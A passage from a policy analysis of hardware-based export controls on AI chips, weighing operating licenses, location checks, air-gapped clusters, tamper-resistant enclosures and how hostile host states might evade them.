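BIS could avoid much of this delay by renewing licenses only when it receives evidence of compliance, such as customer records or the result of a recent site visit. If the host state blocked the visit, the licenses would lapse without BIS having to prove anything. This is probably the greatest advantage of licenses over the Entity List, because a refusal to cooperate would affect the chips the operator already has. This policy would be hard on an operator that wanted to comply but whose government forbade it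 to.

### Time, computation, location and group size

A license can limit more than running time. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, which builds on the RAND proposal, lists arithmetic operations, memory transfers, traffic between chips and energy use among the quantities a chip could meter. It also treats location checks and limits on linked chips as separate mechanisms that could support licensing.

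| What the license depends on | What it would do in the example cluster | Readiness |
|---|---|---|
| Running time | Stop all work on chips without a license | Petrie expected a firmware version within a year |
| Amount of computing | Cap the total work done before renewal | Chips already count many of these quantities, but not securely enough to rely on |
| Location | Stop chips that have left the site, but not a forbidden customer | Researchers have built prototypes of the timing check |
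| Number of linked chips | Prevent large training runs and allow smaller jobs | Still a research proposal, probably based on encrypted links between chips |

Petrie prefers clock cycles because every AI chip can count them and they approximate running time, which is simple to regulate. He also thinks several clocks on the same chip could expose tampering if their readings disagreed.

An allowance of operations limits training directly. If each chip were allowed 10²¹ operations, the cluster could do at most 10²⁵ before renewal, however long it took. An H100 running at peak speed would use up its allowance in about 12 days. But the regulator would have to decide which operations count, and a developer could try to shift its work to those that don't.

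Location is easiest to handle as a condition of renewal. The regulator would send each chip a challenge, time its reply, and sign a new license only if the reply came too quickly for the chip to be in restricted territory. The chip would not need to determine its own location. If the smugglers in the Malaysian shell-company case had bought chips like these, they could still have shipped them to China, but the chips would have stopped working once their licenses ran out.

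Limits on group size fit the remote-access rule better than a location test does. BIS could allow at most 750 H100s to exchange data at high speed, which would keep each group just below 12 million TPP. The operator could still break the rule by renting several groups to one customer, but the limit would make it harder for that customer to train a single large model.

None of the four variants can identify the customer. BIS could refuse licenses for the 2,000 chips it suspects a Chinese developer is renting, but the operator could move the developer to 2,000 others. To be sure of ending the violation, BIS would have to stop nearly the whole cluster, including chips that serve lawful customers.

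Slowing the chips down would do less damage. If each chip without a license dropped to 7.5 percent of its normal speed, the cluster could keep a hospital's records system or a small research project going while staying under the limit:

10,000 × 0.075 × 15,800 = 11.85 million TPP

The rule's limit depends on rated performance, so BIS would have to agree to count throttled chips at their reduced speed. The slowdown would also have to apply to every kind of operation useful for AI, or the operator could work around it.

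### What current chips have and lack

Through its On Demand program, Intel already sells server processors with functions that customers unlock by buying a license. This shows that the basic technique works in ordinary commerce, but it is weak evidence about whether a license check would stop an operator who has physical possession of the chip and the support of a government.

The H100 has several of the necessary parts. According to an Nvidia product document that Petrie cites, the chip verifies its firmware before starting and rejects older versions. It must therefore have some protected memory to record the lowest version it may run. The H100 also has a unique key for attestation. Petrie thinks a license check would be simpler to write than the limits on cryptocurrency mining that Nvidia introduced in 2021, because the chip would not have to distinguish between kinds of work.

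It is unclear how much protected memory is left for recording used licenses. Petrie suggests using eFuses, tiny fuses that a chip can blow but never restore, and guesses that tens or hundreds might be free. If a chip has 100 free eFuses and blows one per license, 90-day licenses would last almost 25 years, but 7-day licenses would use up the supply in less than two. The short licenses that are best for enforcement could therefore be impractical on existing chips.

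Petrie proposes an alternative without the fuses. Each time the chip starts up or runs out of allowance, it generates a request containing a new random number, which the regulator signs. An old reply won't work for a new request, so the chip does not have to remember which licenses it has used. But the operator has to wait for the regulator's reply before the chip can work.

The remaining parts are harder to build. A chip would need meters the operator could not slow down, a stopping mechanism it could not disconnect, and some way to resist or reveal physical tampering. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* warns that engineers designed today's counters and protected memory with different attackers in mind, and calls for rigorous testing before anyone relies on them.

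Estimates of when the technology could be ready differ mainly because they assume different opponents. Petrie thought in April 2024 that a firmware version could be ready within 12 months, but acknowledged that it would be vulnerable to physical attack. CNAS estimated that leading chip companies would need 18 months to four years to make the hardware secure enough. Baker and colleagues, who considered rules that must hold even against a determined state, wrote in 2025 of "unsolved technical problems" and thought that insecure chips might have to be replaced. Their assessment is the most relevant to an uncooperative host state.

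More than two years after Petrie's estimate, Nvidia does not appear to have released license-checking firmware for its AI chips, and it has had little commercial reason to. CNAS (2024) therefore proposed exempting chips from new export restrictions if they had specified security features. *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips*, from rebuilding.tech, similarly suggests allowing additional exports of up to perhaps 1,700 chips if BIS and other agencies certify the hardware as highly secure.

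These incentives would work best for new chips, because BIS can require the maker to install the firmware before export. For chips already abroad, Petrie suggests making future purchases or warranty coverage conditional on a firmware update. An operator in a hostile host state could do without both if it already had all the chips it needed.

### Who signs the licenses

CNAS's design would allow either the manufacturer or a regulator to issue licenses. Petrie argues against letting the manufacturer do it, because it might approve a bad customer to avoid the publicity of a refusal. He would have the regulator make and sign each decision, and use the manufacturer's servers only to deliver the license files.

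Whoever has the signing key can keep any chip running. If the operator of the example cluster got a stolen copy, it could make its own licenses indefinitely. Nvidia could respond by sending out firmware with a new public key, but the operator would have no reason to install it. A theft that might be a temporary emergency in a cooperative country could, in a hostile one, permanently end licensing control over every chip that still accepted the old key.

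A thief could not use the key to shut down honest customers' chips, because chips stop only when they lack a license. An attacker who wanted to cause an outage would instead go after the licensing service, which could be an attractive target if data centers in dozens of countries depended on it.

The regulator could also misuse its position. The United States suspended the Affiliates Rule as part of a trade truce with China, so a host government could reasonably fear that American officials would one day use license renewals as leverage in a tariff dispute. Baker and colleagues advise caution with verification tools that double as enforcement tools, and suggest requiring several parties to approve any enforcement action.

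Petrie mentions requiring signatures from several regulators, perhaps two-thirds of them, to make theft harder. But the number of signatures also determines who can stop the chips. If *n* regulators have keys and a license needs *t* signatures, a thief has to steal *t* keys, and *n* − *t* + 1 regulators have to refuse before a chip stops. With three regulators:

| Signatures needed | Keys a thief has to steal | Refusals needed to stop a chip |
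|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 3 | 1 |

Requiring all three signatures gives the best protection against theft, but it also lets any one government shut down the cluster. Requiring two of the three is a better balance if the aim is to prevent political misuse. Suppose the signers are the United States, Japan and the host state. The United States could cut off the chips only if Japan also refused to sign, since the host would presumably keep signing. A home state that gave the host a key would therefore give up its power to act alone, which is much of what makes licenses useful when the host refuses to cooperate. Sharing the keys among allies instead would at least put a check on the United States.

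Even then, the United States would have more power than the others. In Petrie's design, the regulators' public keys are part of the firmware, which the manufacturer signs with its own secret key. American officials might be able to order Nvidia to change the list of regulators in new chips, and anyone who stole Nvidia's key could produce firmware with no license check. Shared control would therefore have to cover the firmware too.

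### Nvidia's objection and Foster's bill

In August 2025, Nvidia opposed kill switches in exported chips, arguing that there was "no such thing as a 'good' secret backdoor" and that such features were dangerous vulnerabilities (Export Compliance Daily, 2025). The Clipper chip, which the US National Security Agency developed in the 1990s, gives this argument some support. It would have let government agencies listen to calls once they had established their authority to do so. According to *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, it was never widely used, partly because of privacy concerns and weaknesses in the technology.

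The objection is stronger against a remote command than against a license. A chipmaker can publish exactly how a license check works, and the chip does not have to send out customer data or accept an order to stop. CNAS makes a similar argument for its own design. But even with a published design, a customer would still be buying a machine that stops when a foreign government withholds a license file.

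In May 2025, Reuters reported that Representative Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat and former particle physicist who has designed chips, was planning a bill with two parts. One would direct regulators to write rules for tracking chips, and the other would keep chips from starting up unless they were properly licensed under export controls. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia GPU tracking tech proposed by US lawmakers in smuggling crackdown* described the second part as much harder technically.

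The Chip Security Act leaves out the second part. According to CSIS, the draft prohibits features that could disable a chip without due process and leaves the question of slowing chips to a later study. Export Compliance Daily reported that some technology policy experts worried that even location tracking could lead to more intrusive controls. Foster's plan to follow the act with a stricter bill suggests that their worry was reasonable.

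Foster's outline for the 2027 bill, reported in Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear* (2026), leaves open who would sign the licenses, how long they would last and whether the requirement would apply to chips already abroad.

The timing of the check also matters. A chip that checks its license only when it connects to a network might never check if the operator keeps it offline. A chip that checks only at start-up could run for months without another check. To stop the example cluster, the bill would have to require a meter that keeps counting while the chip runs.

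Foster's party will control both houses of Congress from January 2027. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) puts the Democrats' majorities at 259 to 173 or more in the House and 56 to 44 or more in the Senate. Most bills need 60 Senate votes to overcome a filibuster, and President Trump could veto Foster's bill, so Foster would need Republican support. He says the Megaspeed affair has made his colleagues more interested in checking where chips are. They may be more reluctant to let an agency switch chips off.

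## Clusters with no outside network connection

An air-gapped cluster is a group of linked chips with no outside network connection. If the operator of the example cluster disconnects it, the 10,000 chips keep computing, but Nvidia's servers no longer receive replies from them. BIS can't tell from the lack of replies whether the chips are still in the building.

### Why operators disconnect

Armed forces and intelligence agencies isolate computers that handle secrets. AI developers have reason to do the same, because anyone who copies a model's weights, the numbers it learns in training, has the model. According to *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, many leading developers are turning to measures such as air gaps to improve their security. A host government may also want isolation to protect its sovereignty by preventing an American company from collecting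 data about the country's computers. An operator who has shipped half the chips to China also has a reason to keep them offline, since their replies could reveal where they are.

Isolated clusters are common enough that Nvidia plans for them. Nvidia's *Overview and prerequisites* recommends an air-gapped installation for most sites that use Mission Control, its software for running AI data centers. It tells installers to assume a site is isolated unless they have confirmed otherwise.

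A real air gap makes it harder to break the remote-access rule. A customer in Shenzhen cannot log in to an isolated cluster, so it would have to send staff to the site or have couriers carry its data in and the trained model out. But an operator can claim to have an air gap while only blocking connections to Nvidia's servers and keeping a private line open for the customer. Nvidia would receive no signal from the cluster in either case.

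### What works without contact

| Mechanism | What happens without a connection | Would carrying files by hand help? |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring software | Nvidia receives nothing, and the chips keep running | Partly, if the chips sign the records |
| Attestation | No outsider can challenge the chips, and they keep running | Yes |
| Location check by timing | No result, and the chips keep running | No |
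| Remote stop command | The command never arrives, and the chips keep running | No, because the operator would not load it |
| Region lock, which disables a chip that cannot verify its location | The chips stop | No |
| Operating license | The chips run until their allowance ends, then stop or slow down | Yes |
| Cap on how many chips may be linked | The cap keeps working | It needs no files |

Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence belongs in the first row. Nvidia tells installers to test the connection to its servers when something goes wrong.

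A cap on linked chips needs no outside connection because the chip itself enforces it. One proposal, which Ansari traces to a BIS request for public comment, would let chips exchange data at full speed within an approved group but keep communication outside the group below 1 gigabyte per second. BIS could not raise or lower the cap on an isolated cluster unless the operator loaded an update.

No current chip has the proposed bandwidth cap of 1 gigabyte per second, and Ansari rates the idea as speculative. Training methods that need little communication may also make the cap less useful. Startups have already trained models of up to 10 billion parameters (a measure of model size) across continents at ordinary internet speeds, which are well below the cap. A determined operator could also try to remove the cap physically.

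### What silence proves

BIS could treat every cluster that does not respond as a violator. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* suggests a similar rule for slow replies to location checks, under which the regulator could assume that a chip is in a restricted place if the measurements cannot rule it out. How many honest operators BIS's rule would hurt depends on how many of them air-gap their clusters.

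Suppose there are 1,000 clusters abroad and smugglers have diverted 50 of them. All 50 are silent, because a reply from the wrong place would give them away. Of the 950 honest clusters, 10 percent, or 95, are silent too:

share of silent clusters that are diverted = 50 ÷ (50 + 95) ≈ 34 percent

These numbers are only illustrative, since nobody has published real ones. On these assumptions, a silent cluster is about seven times as likely to be diverted as one picked at random, but nearly two-thirds of the silent clusters are honest. That would justify an inquiry, but it is weak grounds for a penalty. The result also changes a lot with the assumptions:

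| Diverted clusters, all silent | Honest clusters that are silent | Share of silent clusters that are diverted |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 2 percent (19) | 72 percent |
| 50 | 10 percent (95) | 34 percent |
| 50 | 40 percent (380) | 12 percent |
| 10 | 10 percent (99) | 9 percent |

The 2 percent row might describe cloud companies, which need a connection to serve their customers. Silence from one of the "neoclouds" that Nvidia now requires to use Fleet Intelligence would therefore be fairly strong evidence. The 40 percent row might describe government laboratories, whose silence would be weak evidence.

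BIS could learn more from a cluster's silence if honest operators registered their isolated sites in advance. An operator would give the serial numbers, the address and the reason for the air gap, and have the chips pass one location check before disconnecting them. If 80 of the 95 honest operators did this, 65 silent clusters would remain unexplained, of which 50, or 77 percent, are diverted.

If registering required only a form, smugglers would register too. Suppose 10 of the 50 diverted clusters were registered with false papers. Then 40 of the 55 unregistered silent clusters (73 percent) would be diverted, but so would 10 of the 90 registered ones (11 percent). BIS would still have to check registered sites occasionally.

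A register would work worst in host states that refuse to cooperate. The government could forbid operators to register, or its defense ministry might refuse to give Washington the address of a military site. Many of the clusters that BIS could not explain would then be legitimate, and the share of unexplained clusters that were diverted could be closer to 34 percent than to 77.

The Center for Cybersecurity Policy & Law's *Congress' Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* argues that BIS might be unable to interpret even accurate location data without more context. When a cluster goes silent, BIS could get some context from how its chips stopped replying. If 5 percent of chips fail each year, the example cluster of 10,000 loses about 10 a week. If all 10,000 stop replying in the same minute, the likely cause is a cut cable or a decision to disconnect. If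 800 stop replying over two weeks, one server at a time, someone may be removing them.

BIS could also use evidence from outside the building. Ansari mentions electricity use and infrared images of waste heat as ways to find large clusters. At 700 watts each, the example cluster's chips alone would draw about 7 megawatts at full load. If the site goes cold after the chips stop replying, someone has probably moved them or shut them down. A warm site is weaker evidence, because BIS cannot distinguish AI training from other heavy computing by power readings alone. Ansari also notes that no published study measures how often this kind of detection gives false alarms.

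### Files carried by hand

Isolated sites already bring in software by hand. Nvidia's *Downloading NMC Artifacts with nmc-airgap and Helper Scripts* describes a tool that collects the files on a connected machine, then checks that they are intact after someone moves them to the isolated site. Staff could bring in operating licenses the same way. At 500 bytes each, licenses for 10,000 chips would total 5 megabytes.

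The same trip could bring evidence out:

1. BIS gives a courier a file with a new random challenge for each chip.
2. At the site, each chip signs its challenge, along with its firmware version and the reading on its usage meter.
3. The courier brings the signed replies back, and BIS checks them against the manufacturer's records.
4. BIS issues new licenses only for the chips that replied.

BIS would learn from these replies that the chips are genuine, that they were working at some time between the courier's departure and return, and how much they have computed since the last trip. Ordinary log files, such as those Fleet Intelligence writes in its offline mode (Nvidia, 2026), are much weaker evidence because an operator could edit them unless the chips had signed their contents.

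The signed replies a courier collects from a cluster would not show where the chips are. Ten thousand 32-byte challenges take up only 320 kilobytes, so the operator could email them to Shenzhen, have the chips there sign them, and give the courier the replies the same afternoon.

Location checks based on timing do not work if a courier carries the messages. Each millisecond of round-trip time allows for up to 100 km of distance, and no two places on Earth are more than about 20,000 km apart, so a reply that takes longer than 200 milliseconds does not rule out any location. A courier takes far longer than that. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* lists the compatibility of location checks with air gaps as an open research question.

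An export control officer could prove much more by bringing the challenges in person. The officer would keep them secret until reaching the servers, connect a trusted timing device and accept only replies that arrived within a millisecond or so. Replicas could not sign, and chips in Shenzhen could not answer in time over a hidden line. But the host can block an on-site check. Leaving a sealed timing device behind would avoid repeat visits, but the host could then move it with the chips.

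Couriers would also have to come often. Exame's *Nvidia exige rastreamento de chips para novos parceiros no Sudeste Asiático* (2026) reports that prosecutors in the Super Micro case allege about $510 million of servers reached China in a few weeks in April and May 2025. A courier who came quarterly could have missed these shipments until they were over.

Hand delivery also gives the operator more time after a cut-off. An online service can spread out the expiry dates, but a courier renews all the licenses at once. If, the day after delivering a batch of 30-day licenses, BIS decided to end renewals, the operator would have almost 300,000 chip-days left, twice the average with evenly spread dates.

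### Failing open or failing closed

Operating licenses fail closed. A chip that fails open instead keeps running when a required check or renewal does not arrive.

The case for failing open is that most missed checks could have innocent causes, such as a broken cable, a software fault or a courier who missed a flight. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* warns that even rare false alerts can disrupt training when a cluster has thousands of chips. Suppose a fault wrongly stops each chip once every 10,000 days (about 27 years). The example cluster would then lose a chip a day on average, and a training run that used every chip might be interrupted just as often.

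Failing closed is attractive because an operator can defeat a fail-open check by unplugging a network cable. BIS can send someone to find out why the replies have stopped if the country cooperates, but in a host state that turns officers away, the operator can stay silent for years while its chips keep running. However, if all 145 silent clusters in the earlier example failed closed, 95 honest operators would lose the use of their chips. Couriers could keep the 80 registered ones supplied with licenses, but the other 15 would still be shut down.

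It therefore makes sense for chips to keep working after a missed check where BIS can follow up on site, and to stop working where it cannot. BIS would have to decide which rule applies to a chip before it is exported.

Slowing chips down is a middle course. In a RAND design that Ansari describes, a chip runs at 1 percent of its normal performance once its license expires, which would leave the example cluster with the computing power of about 100 H100s.

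BIS could instead penalize operators for failing to report. Baker and colleagues note that rules can define a refusal to cooperate as a procedural violation. If the terms of sale required regular signed records, BIS would only have to show that the records had not arrived, and could then withhold further shipments. This would be gentler on operators who had good reasons for not reporting, but it would not stop the chips already in use.

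### What bills and products require

Congress is moving toward checks that fail open. In June, *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (Huizenga, 2026) proposed adding a version of the Chip Security Act to the annual defense bill. It would require the Commerce Department to issue a final rule within a year. The rule "may include a reporting requirement" for cases where a security mechanism fails to confirm that a chip has not gone to a restricted destination, so the department could omit the requirement. If it is included, companies would get reasonable time to check or repair the mechanism before reporting.

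The amendment still would not direct the department to require a kill switch, so chips that stopped reporting could keep running. Eastland's account of the negotiations suggests the final text will be similar.

The amendment still accepts on-site audits in place of location checks for isolated sites. In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026) objects that the bill requires only "periodic" audits. An operator who knows the date can move evidence off the site, so Rehman wants random or very short-notice visits, as in nuclear inspections. The objection is sound, though Rehman claims no legal expertise.

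The amendment would also let the department accept other mechanisms that give "significant confidence" that a chip has not been diverted. Signed records carried by hand might qualify if an auditor had separately confirmed the chip's location. The department could set different requirements for different regions and companies, and could keep a record of each chip's location and current user. That record could serve as the register of isolated sites.

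Chips with Nvidia's monitoring software also keep running when they stop sending reports. Jacobs reports in *Nvidia's new monitoring software shows where AI GPUs are running worldwide* that the software cannot disable a chip or change how it runs, even if Nvidia sees the chip in a forbidden country. Nvidia's new requirement for neoclouds does not change what their chips do when the reports stop.

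BIS also cannot assume that every connected customer shares its chips' locations. In November 2026, Tom's Hardware reported that Nvidia did not automatically receive location data from every user of the software. Before treating a missing location as suspicious, BIS would have to check whether the operator had ever agreed to share it.

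## What a state can do to chips in its possession

A host government that controls a data center can take some of the chips to a laboratory. Attestation relies on a secret key inside each chip, and an operating license relies on a check that runs on the chip. If the government's engineers can extract the key or tamper with the check, they may be able to fake the chip's location or keep it running after BIS has stopped issuing licenses. They can spend years on the problem and ruin a few hundred chips while they learn, with no reason to fear prosecution at home.

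Ansari divides attackers into three groups. Companies that want to avoid a rule would mostly look for weaknesses in software. Well-funded non-state groups could also attack selected chips physically. Governments could reverse-engineer a chip or alter its circuits, using the kind of specialized laboratory where engineers study faulty chips. A private operator of the example cluster would start in the first group but would gain the resources of the third if the host state helped.

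### How far one success spreads

| What the attacker does | What it gains | How many chips one success affects |
|---|---|---|
| Reads out a chip's secret key | Can sign false statements in that chip's name | One |
| Alters the firmware | Can remove a license check or falsify usage records | One if it has to work on each chip by hand, or every chip of that model if it finds a flaw in the software |
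| Replaces parts | Can bypass a protected component or give it false readings | One chip or server |
| Steals the maker's signing key | Can write firmware that the chips accept as genuine | Every chip that trusts the key |

Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, consider the secret key the main security issue for location checks. If the host extracted the key from a chip and sent the chip to Shenzhen, an ordinary computer at the approved site could answer every challenge in its place. BIS would receive fast, correctly signed replies and have no reason to investigate. This is worse for BIS than an air-gapped cluster, because BIS would at least notice that the cluster wasn't replying.

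Ansari worries more about sabotage in the supply chain than about attacks on finished chips. Someone who added a back door during design, packaging or manufacture could compromise an entire production run. Most host states have no access to those stages, but one with a chip-packaging plant on its territory might.

The protected modes of current chips were not designed to withstand a state that has physical possession of them. According to SecurityWeek, researchers showed in 2025 that an attacker with physical access could defeat the latest protected modes from Intel and AMD, and that this also breaks attestation for Nvidia's AI chips, which relies on those modes. AMD said it planned no fix because physical attacks are outside the product's scope, and Intel took the same position, according to The Hacker News (2025). The Hacker News found no evidence that anyone had used the attack outside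 research.

The makers' position is reasonable for ordinary cloud computing, where the company that owns the building has a reputation to protect, but it excludes the case of a hostile host state. *TEEs Are The Worst They'll Ever Be*, a post on the forum of the blockchain company Flashbots, is more optimistic about the technology. It blames past failures on weak demand for high security, and cites a memory protection that Intel removed because it slowed the processor. On this view, chipmakers could do much better if customers or governments insisted. Such improvements would help only with future chips.

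### The cost of a break

An attacker pays once to discover a method and may then have to pay again for each chip:

total cost = cost of discovery + (cost per chip × number of chips)

Suppose the host has already found a way to free the chips from American control, and using it costs $5,000 per chip in labor and equipment. Freeing all 10,000 chips in the example cluster would cost $50 million. If we assume for illustration that an H100 is worth $25,000, the chips are worth $250 million, so the host would spend a fifth of their value.

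Chips can cost much more where buyers cannot get them legally. Procurement records that Reuters found show that a Chinese university paid a reseller about $61,000 each for two H200s. A $5,000 break would equal only 8 percent of that price.

A method that spreads by software changes the calculation:

| Type of break | 760 chips | 10,000 chips | 100,000 chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| $5,000 for each chip | $3.8 million | $50 million | $500 million |
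| $50,000 for each chip | $38 million | $500 million | $5 billion |
| $50 million once, then copied at almost no cost | $50 million | $50 million | $50 million |

The host could also give or sell a software break to other governments. A designer can make this less likely by giving every chip its own secrets, so that breaking one chip does not unlock others.

Ansari considers it economically implausible for even a very capable state to alter or probe thousands of chips individually. That may be right, but Ansari gives no cost per chip, and Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, say that the cost per device is difficult to estimate. A government could easily afford the work at $5,000 per chip, but at $50,000 it would cost twice what the chips are worth, and only a government that could not buy replacements would consider it.

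The first column of the table is a reason for caution even if the cost is high. About 760 H100s exceed the limit in BIS's remote-access rule, and a defense ministry might be willing to pay $38 million for a cluster that size if nobody else could switch it off. A laboratory that could finish 20 chips a day would need 500 days for the whole 10,000-chip cluster but only 38 days for 760 chips.

Petrie has also proposed a chip that would take more work to break. Instead of one license check, it would have thousands of tiny ones, each controlling a circuit that the chip needs. Ansari describes a version with 10,000 checks of about 40,000 transistors each:

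10,000 × 40,000 = 400 million transistors

Together, the checks would use about 0.5 percent of the H100's 80 billion transistors. An attacker might have to defeat many checks on every chip. But all of them would be exposed across the chip's surface, and Ansari doubts that 40,000 transistors per check leave enough room for the protections common in bank cards. If the checks all had the same design, they could also share the same flaw.

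### A sealed chip with its own guard

Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025), in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, propose the most ambitious defense. They wrote their three-part study for ARIA, a British government agency that funds research. A flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or flexHEG, would work as follows:

1. The maker seals the AI chip and its memory in a protective enclosure, together with a second chip called a guarantee processor.
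2. The guarantee processor sits between the AI chip and the outside world. It can read the data and instructions that pass in either direction.
3. It checks the work against a set of rules and signs a statement about the result. For example, it could certify that a training run stayed below a certain number of operations without revealing the model.
4. If the owner or a regulator has set it up to enforce the rules, it can also block work that breaks them.
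5. Sensors watch for intrusion, with a battery in case someone cuts the power. One kind measures a fine conductive mesh in the enclosure's walls, because damage to the mesh changes its electrical properties.
6. If the sensors detect an intrusion, the device erases its secret keys. It can also destroy the AI chip by blowing a large number of microscopic fuses.

The designers would publish everything, so a foreign government could look for back doors. They would keep the self-destruct mechanism separate from the guarantee processor, so nobody could trigger it remotely. This answers part of Nvidia's objection to kill switches. But the guarantee processor could, for example, require a firmware update every three months and block the chip if none arrived. A host government would see little difference between that and an operating license.

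The chip's owner, a single regulator or a group of states could set the rules. Choosing among them involves the same trade-off as sharing the signing keys for operating licenses.

### Destroying the chip or leaving a trace

A chip's enclosure can be tamper-evident, like a seal that shows when someone has broken it, or tamper-responsive, like the self-destructing flexHEG. Petrie and Aarne think a seal can deter an attacker who wants to stay hidden. It will not stop an attacker who does not mind discovery, so the enclosure has to disable the chip before that attacker can reach it.

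Ansari argues for tamper evidence, modeled on international nuclear inspections. A government could still attack its own chips, but it would leave traces that an inspector might find. This standard is sensible for a treaty whose members accept inspections, but in a host state that turns inspectors away, tampering could go unnoticed for years.

*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* suggests deriving a chip's secret key from measurements of its enclosure. Breaking the enclosure would change the measurements, and the chip could no longer produce the right signature. BIS could then detect the damage without sending anyone. The method would also protect a chip with no power. BIS could not check an air-gapped cluster this way, however, until a courier brought back the signed replies.

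Self-destruction works partly by raising the price of failure. How well it deters the host depends on whether the chips still have valid licenses. Suppose each attempt costs $5,000 and a working chip is worth $25,000. Once BIS has stopped the licenses and the chips no longer run, the host has little to lose by trying. In purely financial terms, it gains from any method that works more than 20 percent of the time:

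$5,000 ÷ $25,000 = 0.2

With a 50 percent success rate, the host would spend $50 million and end up with 5,000 working chips worth $125 million. With a 10 percent success rate, it would lose money but still have 1,000 working chips, more than enough to exceed the 12 million TPP limit. Self-destruction is a better deterrent before a cut-off than after one, because while the licenses are still valid, each failure destroys a chip the host could have gone on using.

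### Unsolved problems

AI chips are hard to seal in an enclosure. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) points out that both the cooling and the fast links between chips have to pass through it. An Nvidia B200 gives off up to 1,200 watts of heat, according to Petrie and Aarne. An enclosure between the chip and its cooler would have to be very thin and conduct heat well. One that also surrounded the cooler would need openings for air or liquid, which an attacker might exploit.

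A larger enclosure is easier to design because it does not have to fit closely around a particular chip. But chips fail, and for security nobody should open the enclosure once the maker has sealed it. The table assumes that 5 percent of chips fail each year and that any enclosure, whatever its size, costs $5,000 to break:

| Chips in each enclosure | Enclosures in the example cluster | Chance of at least one failed chip in an enclosure each year | Cost of breaking them all |
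|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 | 5 percent | $50 million |
| 8 (one server) | 1,250 | 34 percent | $6.25 million |
| 72 (one large rack) | 139 | 98 percent | $0.7 million |

A bigger enclosure would probably cost more to break, so the difference shown in the last column is too large. Still, an attacker who opens a rack gets 72 chips for one success. The maker could include spare chips to cover failures, at the customer's expense.

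Enclosures for smaller devices show what is possible today. In April 2025, Petrie and Aarne counted only four devices with the top rating under FIPS 140, the security standard for such enclosures, all made by IBM or Private Machines. Nobody had publicly broken any of the four, although someone had broken an older IBM device. Petrie and Aarne still think governments can probably defeat the best current enclosures. Neither company has published much about how its protections work, so outsiders can't easily judge how strong they are.

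Publishing a flexHEG's design would not solve the problem of trust on its own, because a buyer also needs to know that the finished chip matches the design. MIRI's *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, identifies this difficulty of auditing hardware as the biggest problem with using protected modes for AI rules. Baker and colleagues list several related tasks that researchers have yet to complete:

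- a way to compare a scan of a chip with its published design
- thoroughly vetted, open designs for on-chip security features, including protection against tampering
- tamper-proof enclosures for servers
- tests in which skilled attackers try to defeat all of these

Chipmakers would then have to adopt the designs. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* adds that the protections would have to suit many kinds of chips and networks and keep the owner's data private.

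David Dalrymple, who came up with the flexHEG idea, originally wanted a device that would enforce agreed rules without reporting to any authority. Petrie and colleagues concluded that this was probably infeasible, at least at first, because everyone would have to trust that the protections were almost flawless. Early versions would probably need occasional physical inspections and a register of who owned the devices and where they were. In an uncooperative host state, the best hardware defense on offer would therefore still depend on inspections that the government can block.

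### Chips already sold

There are four ways to add controls, and each has a different problem with chips that are already abroad.

| Type of change | Could it reach chips already abroad? | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| New hardware built into the chip | No | Takes years to design and produce |
| Hardware added to existing servers | Yes, if the operator lets someone install it | Easier to separate from the chip |
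| Firmware update | Yes, if the operator installs it | Relies on whatever physical security the chip already has |
| Software on the server | Yes, if the operator runs it | Can document work but cannot stop the operator from using other software |

None of these measures works on an existing chip without the operator's help, which a state-backed operator can refuse. BIS would then have to wait for the operator's chips to wear out or become obsolete.

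Petrie and Aarne estimate that adding flexHEG hardware to all the leading chip designs would take one to four years. Older chips would take another 2.7 to 3.9 years to stop being useful for the most advanced AI development, based on data from the research institute Epoch AI. The total is 3.7 to 7.9 years from the day the manufacturer starts work. CNAS's estimate of 18 months to four years for development is similar, and it allows four more years for the technology to spread, according to Ansari.

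In the same study, Petrie and Aarne set a goal of large-scale deployment by 2027. They estimated that if chipmakers had begun in April 2025, when the study came out, all the leading designs would have had built-in hardware between 2026 and 2029, so the goal was achievable only near the early end of that range. The older chips would have remained useful until between the end of 2028 and early 2033.

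Retrofitting should be faster. In November 2024, Scher and Thiergart thought researchers could design and test one kind of flexHEG in less than two years, then attach it to existing chips. Petrie and Aarne mention a prototype that measures a chip's power use, but measuring power is much easier than keeping a government out of a sealed box.

An old chip can also remain a problem for BIS long after the leading AI developers stop using it. If most of the example cluster's H100s still worked in 2033, they would be far above the current TPP limit. Petrie and colleagues accept that some large groups of chips will always lack flexHEGs, and note that a state able to make its own chips could leave the controls out.

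Better hardware cannot settle every question about how chips are used, either. A guarantee processor can distinguish between two jobs only if their computations differ. It could not detect whether a customer searching for flaws in a computer system meant to repair or exploit them.

Honest operators would have to pay for these controls too. Petrie and Aarne's rough guess is that an acceptable cost increase would be 1 or 2 percent ordinarily, 5 percent if regulations required the hardware, and 20 percent with strong political support. For chips worth $250 million, 5 percent is $12.5 million and 20 percent is $50 million. The higher figure equals what a hostile government would pay to remove the controls in the $5,000-per-chip example. Testing the new parts might also delay deliveries.

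### Whether delay is enough

Advocates of hardware controls can reply that a lock does not have to be perfect. Ansari makes a version of this argument for private attackers, for whom breaking the rules only has to cost more than following them. Delay also helps, because AI chips age quickly. If a host took two years to break the locks on its chips, the chips would have lost much of their value for advanced AI work.

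In the RAND working paper, the researcher Lennart Heim, Baker and others warn that states could probably get around controls built into or attached to chips until there is substantial progress on the open problems. Their fallback, replacing insecure chips, would need the host's permission. In earlier work that Ansari cites, Heim and two co-authors also warned that intrusive controls on computing could infringe civil liberties and entrench existing inequalities of power, which stronger enclosures would not prevent.

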